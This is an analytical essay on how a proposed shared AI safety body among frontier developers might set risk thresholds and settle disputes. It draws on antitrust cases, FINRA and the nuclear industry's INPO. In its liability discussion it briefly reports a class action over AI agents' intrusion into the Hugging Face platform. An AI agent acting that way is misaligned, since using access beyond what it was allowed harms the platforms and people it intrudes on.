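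### Who would gain from a common threshold

Competition is the clearest reason for developers to want a shared limit, because no company would fall behind by waiting if all of them had to wait. The Business Times reported that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

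Several developers make safety promises that depend on what their rivals do. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's 2025 framework let it relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protection. Google DeepMind said in its framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on the rest of the field.

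The running example treats each developer's preferred threshold as fixed, but it could depend on what other developers do. If A would accept 20 when everyone follows it but only 40 when acting alone, separate negotiations with A would reveal only the 40. A body that could verify compliance might therefore produce a stricter threshold than any member's public policy suggests. Without verification, members who promise to comply only if others do have an excuse to relax their thresholds as soon as they suspect a rival of not complying.

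Rivalry between developers also makes agreement harder. A strict threshold hurts a company that is about to release its best model more than one that has just released its own, and the two can switch places within months. Members might prefer to postpone the decision, hoping to negotiate from a better position later.

Liability also gives developers one reason to want a common standard and another to make it easy to meet. Duball notes that Anthropic warned investors about unpredictable legal claims and that OpenAI faces a class action over its AI agents' intrusion into the software platform Hugging Face. Following a recognised standard can help a company argue in court that it took reasonable care, but failing to meet one it helped write could strengthen the case against it.

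Meta prefers to leave each company responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Two arguments support this position. First, nobody knows the right thresholds yet, and companies trying different methods may find errors that a single method would spread across the industry. Second, a standard written by three companies that mostly sell access to closed models may rely on controls that an open model cannot have.

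But a company does not bear all the harm its model could cause, so its sense of responsibility may lead it to take risks that others would refuse. Learning from different methods is also less attractive if the first serious failure could be catastrophic. Meta's case is therefore stronger against imposing one set of safeguards than against shared incident reports or tests, which would help show which company's method works.

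Huang argued at the White House that safety and innovation do not conflict, because developers also build technology to make AI safer. His company, Nvidia, sells chips to most of the industry and would probably lose sales in a long slowdown, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong. Better monitoring and security let developers release models that would otherwise be too dangerous. The argument is weaker when those safeguards are not ready, because developers must then either wait or accept the risk.

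Open models would create a dispute over SAFA's membership. 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers would probably be outside the first round of assessments but could become subject to SAFA's standards if their models reached its benchmarks. They would have had little part in writing those standards. Leaving these developers out makes it easier to reach an early agreement but harder to get them to comply later.

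Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has objected that a body of leading developers would be a cartel. The concern is that its members would use safety rules to keep out smaller rivals, for instance by requiring tests that only large companies can afford. Cohere later signed the Paris call, with its promise of common technical standards, so it seems to object to who writes the standards.

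American antitrust law also addresses this danger. In a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members and defeated a proposal to approve plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. The Court held that the association's role in setting standards did not protect the manufacturers from an antitrust claim. In an earlier case about engineers' fees, the Court had rejected public safety as a justification for an agreement not to compete on price.

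These rulings do not forbid safety standards. A common test open to every developer would be fairly easy to defend, but an agreement among three competitors to delay their products looks much more like the restraint that antitrust law is meant to prevent. A statute could remove most of the legal doubt by having the government set the limit. Amodei's proposals to Congress would do this for the waiting period. A private body would have to be careful about imposing a waiting period, even though that is the measure that would slow the race.

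### Procedures and numbers

| Text | What companies accept in common | Who chooses the level of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Publish a framework with thresholds | Each company |
| EU code, safety chapter | Assess four named risks and justify the result to a regulator | Each company, subject to questions from the AI Office |
| White House accord | Monitoring, auditors and a board committee | Each company |
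| SAFA, as planned | Tests, incident reports and certified auditors | Undecided |

Companies can accept common procedures without settling who is too cautious or too lax. Under the accord, an auditor could confirm that C applies its threshold of 50 and D its threshold of 80, and both would pass. The audits would still have some value, because a company could no longer quietly ignore its own policy. Over time, they might also let outsiders compare the companies' thresholds, if the auditors publish enough detail and use similar tests.

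Most of the shared numerical thresholds that already bind developers come from legislatures. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. These thresholds are easy to check, but they measure the amount of computation used in training, and a smaller model may be more dangerous than a larger one. Lawmakers use them to decide which developers to regulate, and let the developers decide what level of capability counts as dangerous.

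The developers' leaders have been more willing to propose time periods: up to 30 days for a review before release, and 60 to 90 days before a new model can help train its successor. Companies can follow the same schedule without revealing their test results or accepting anyone else's definition of danger. But the delay would be the same for harmless models as for those close to dangerous, unless the companies first agreed on a test to distinguish them.

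## What different escalation paths would do in a body of AI developers

Developers who agree on audits and reporting can still disagree about thresholds. A body such as SAFA would need a way to settle disputes that its members cannot settle themselves. No body of AI developers has a record of doing this, so the comparison of four escalation paths below is analysis rather than evidence. It uses the running example, and the real arrangements cited for each path are only rough parallels.

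As before, A, B, C and D want the threshold t at 20, 30, 50 and 80, and each loses 25 points if there is no standard. Under unanimity they are deadlocked, because A won't accept a threshold above 45 and D won't accept one below 55.

| Path | Resulting threshold | Extra cost of leaving needed to keep all four |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives negotiate | None, unless they trade other matters | None |
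| An independent board rules 35 | 35 | 20 points |
| A public authority imposes 35 | 35 | 20 points, which the authority can impose |
| The strictest proposal applies until they agree | 20 | 35 points |

### Chief executives

Chief executives would face the same problem as their delegates, because no terms on the disputed issue are acceptable to every developer. They could settle only by bringing other issues into the deal, such as the outside testers and later starting date in the earlier package.

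The best reason to involve chief executives is that they can make such trades. They control staff and computing power that delegates do not, and a company has little reason to abandon a deal its own leader made. The central bank governors settled the output floor in a similar way, by combining a midpoint with concessions on timing.

The most tempting trades between AI developers are commercial, and rivals who exchange commercial favours for votes on a release rule risk an antitrust case. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that when competitors agree to limit output, US courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without considering its justification. Companies that lose such cases can owe triple damages.

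### An independent board

If a board decides on 35, D loses 45 points by complying. If D leaves and carries on as it would with no standard, it loses 25 points. D therefore leaves unless it would lose at least 20 more points by doing so, perhaps because customers or insurers avoid developers outside the body.

More generally, if each developer loses p extra points by leaving, A stays only if the ruling is at most 45 + p, and D stays only if it is at least 55 − p.

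| Extra cost of leaving | Rulings that keep all four members |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 5 | 50 |
| 10 | 45 to 55 |
| 20 | 35 to 65 |
| 35 | 20 to 80 |

A board that wants to keep its members will therefore move towards 50 when members lose little by leaving, even if the evidence supports 35. Members who cannot outvote the board can still influence it by threatening to leave.

One departure can also lead to others. Suppose each remaining member loses 12 more points by competing with D, which is not bound by the standard. Under a threshold of 35, A and C would then lose 27 points each. They would lose only 25 with no standard, so they would leave too.

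The argument for a board is that experts with no product to release can end a deadlock that the companies cannot. The W3C's Council is similar. It can overrule an objector, but a browser maker can still decline to implement the standard.

A board also depends on its members for money and access to models. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare developers who fund their own evaluators to the banks and companies that paid agencies to rate their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. They propose funding the work of defining "safe" entirely from outside the industry and letting developers fund shared testing equipment.

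Antitrust law complicates this path too. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, includes a version in which one auditor tests several developers' models and all the developers pause if any model fails. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, provided each developer contracts separately with the auditor. But one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

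### A public authority

A public authority can provide the missing 20 points, for instance with a fine. If D thinks the authority is only 50% likely to enforce the fine, it has to be worth 40 points. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes civil penalties that are tied to a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate "significant penalties" for frontier developers operating there, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

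Unlike a private board, an authority can act on behalf of people outside the industry. A legal mandate would also avoid most of the antitrust problem. NERC's board had this kind of legal backing when it overrode its voters on cold-weather rules, because a federal regulator could make the text compulsory.

However, the authority may be weak or politically controlled. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) describes a federal testing centre with no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing research, and former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

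The president could also veto a federal law. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, gives the Democrats at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November elections, so an override would need many Republican votes.

States may act sooner. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports recommendations that California set the baseline standards itself and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

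### The strictest proposal until agreement

If the strictest proposal applies until the members agree, t is 20 and A loses nothing. It has no reason to accept any other number, however long the talks last. D loses 60 points and C loses 30, so both would leave a voluntary body unless leaving had worse consequences for them.

The voting rule makes a large difference. If three votes are enough to replace the interim threshold, B, C and D can move it to any number up to 40 without A's vote. B would block anything higher, because it loses 10 points at 40, the same as at 20.

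This path protects the public while the members argue, and a developer that wants a lax rule gains nothing by delaying. But a rival with no model ready could propose a very strict limit just to hold up someone else's release.

The US government imposed something similar on Anthropic in June 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that an export-control order froze the company's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure. Unlike A in the example, the government eventually changed its position, perhaps because it also wanted American companies to stay ahead of foreign ones.

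### FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission

Several proposals for AI cite FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory organisation. Most of its rules need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's *Rulemaking Process* and the law that governs it set out these steps:

1. FINRA's staff draft a rule and consult advisory committees, including one for large firms.
2. The board asks for public comments, usually for 60 days, or sends the proposal straight to the SEC.
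3. The SEC publishes the proposal and takes its own comments, often for 21 days.
4. The SEC approves or rejects it, normally within 45 days of publication. It can extend this to 240 days.
5. FINRA announces the rule and the date on which it takes effect.

On 2 January 2024, FINRA filed a change to its rule on brokers who borrow from customers. The SEC published the proposal on 22 January, and the comment period closed on 12 February. Some changes can take effect without waiting for approval. For example, a 2024 amendment concerning the public database of brokers took effect when FINRA filed it, according to the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking*.

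If the SEC misses its final deadline on a proposed FINRA rule, the law treats the rule as approved, so the SEC cannot block it by doing nothing. The SEC can amend FINRA's rules itself, and firms can appeal FINRA's punishments to the SEC. Since June 2025, even an expulsion for unpaid fines has had to wait until the SEC finishes its review or the firm's time to request one runs out, according to PolicyRisk's *FINRA Pauses Broker Expulsions for SEC's Thorough Review Process*.

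In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it. Without such a supervisor, SAFA could not make membership compulsory, so D could leave. Smaller firms would also have nowhere to challenge a rule that favoured the largest members.

The body would also lose some legal protection. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix commission rates despite antitrust law, because the SEC had authority to supervise those rates. The White House accord endorses meetings at which AI companies set safety standards, and Austin compares this to a "soft antitrust waiver". But she notes that the administration could still threaten enforcement against any coordination it disliked, including a slowdown.

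Supervision does not guarantee strictness. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labeled none in the first year, although a consulting firm that advises securities litigators thought at least 13 qualified. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) would give self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role.

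The SEC might also be a poor supervisor for AI. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering putting an AI body under the SEC. The agency has long overseen private regulators, but its expertise is in securities. To judge a test of biological risk, it would probably have to rely on the AI body's own staff, which would leave that staff with much of the real authority.

### Nuclear power's private inspectors

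American electricity companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, evaluate each plant about every two years. INPO keeps its ratings from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives at a closed annual meeting. The companies' joint insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums.

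INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that licenses plants, writes binding rules and can shut a plant down. The Commission accepts training programmes that INPO's academy has accredited, but it keeps its own inspectors and powers.

At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, private escalation seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, pressed the plant's owner for years to improve, with too little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism of the management to the company's board, and the company's top two executives left in 1988.

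The industry also had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. An accident at one plant could turn the public against every company, and most companies at the time served separate territories. AI developers share the first problem, but they compete for the same customers, so a developer could also gain business when a rival fails an evaluation.

### What is different about AI

Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, which is why Hassabis's plan calls for quarterly updates. A rule that used all of FINRA's 60-day comment period and the SEC's 45-day review would take 105 days plus drafting time, so its test could be obsolete before the rule applied. A body could put the procedure in a rule and let its staff update the tests separately. But a score of 35 on an old test might correspond to 50 on a new one, and a developer that lost the first argument could reopen it by disputing how scores are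 converted.

Audits can also come too late. Tam notes in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A developer might release several models between audits.

Developers hold most of the evidence. Nguyen and colleagues say that outside evaluators currently get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. They recommend multi-year agreements that combine funding with access, including access to models a company uses only internally.

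A board could also treat missing evidence as a bad sign. If it set the threshold at 20 whenever D withheld its results and at 35 after ordinary results, D would lose 60 points by withholding and 45 by cooperating. D would cooperate unless it expected its results to justify a threshold below 20, or preferred to leave.

Most of the people a dangerous model might harm do not belong to the body. If A, B and C settle on 44, the only objector is D, which wants a laxer threshold. A public representative with the right to escalate could challenge 44 as too high without having a veto over everything else.

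The body may also have to decide before a planned release, when waiting harms the developer with a finished model much more than its rivals. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, writes that a voluntary federal review of up to 30 days would reportedly limit access to the model even for the developer's own employees.

### Designing the path

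The following invented timetable fits an escalation path into a 30-day review.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer hands over the model and its own test results |
| 12 | Independent testers report |
| 15 | Delegates settle the dispute or pass it up |
| 18 | Chief executives settle it or pass it up |
| 25 | The board rules |
| 30 | Planned release |

Short time limits stop a member from winning by delay. But 12 days is too little for a laboratory study that takes months, and the FDA's experience is a reason for caution about decisions made near a deadline. If escalation becomes quick and easy, members also have less reason to settle on their own. The body must also decide what happens if the board misses its day-25 deadline. If the developer can then release the model, it gains by withholding evidence, but if it must wait, its rivals gain by slowing the board down.

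**A named decider** would help members predict the ruling, which would make it easier for them to settle. In the federal scheme Nolan describes, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, but a mix of officials conducts the review. But members would fight over the appointment. 李 reports that SAFA's planners discussed a former Trump adviser and a former Biden official for senior posts.

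**Published reasons** let outsiders see whether a body treats similar companies alike. They would also address smaller developers' complaint that only a few large firms know what the unpublished federal framework contains. But reasons can reveal how to misuse a model, and companies may share less if they expect publication. INPO's confidentiality probably encourages candour. As a compromise, Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings, giving findings to the developer in confidence and classifying details of dangerous capabilities.

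**An interim rule** with a fixed end could protect the public without giving A a permanent veto. Suppose a standard lasts a year, and disputed cases start with three months at 20 followed by nine at the board's 35. The average is 31.25. If escalating still takes 10 points from each developer, and D would lose enough by leaving that it stays, all four will accept an immediate deal anywhere from 21.25 to 41.25. Without the interim rule, they would accept 25 to 45. The interim rule makes the likely deal stricter while still giving A a reason to negotiate. However, it may needlessly delay a safe model for three months, long enough for a rival to overtake it.

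### What the proposals leave open

The leaders of AI developers agree on outside testing but not on who should make the final decision. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release from the start. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants an American-led international forum that certifies countries and companies, using access to advanced models as leverage. But OpenAI's proposal for domestic oversight would not let the evaluator block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

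| Proposal | Board | Voting rule | Final authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Mostly independent, with industry, government and open-source members | Not stated | Not stated, beyond federal oversight |
| SAFA, as reported | Candidates under discussion | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic | None, since an agency would act | Not applicable | Government, with judicial safeguards |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Seats for allied governments and public-interest groups | Not stated | Not stated |

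The power of an independent majority would depend on the voting rule. Five independent members on a board of nine could set a threshold alone by simple majority, but they would need at least one more vote under a two-thirds rule. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time, so counting independent seats only at the start is not enough.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told Fortune that a voluntary scheme needs a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Hassabis does not say who would judge when the tests are reliable enough to make his scheme mandatory, who would decide on the slowdown he describes, or how a developer could challenge it.
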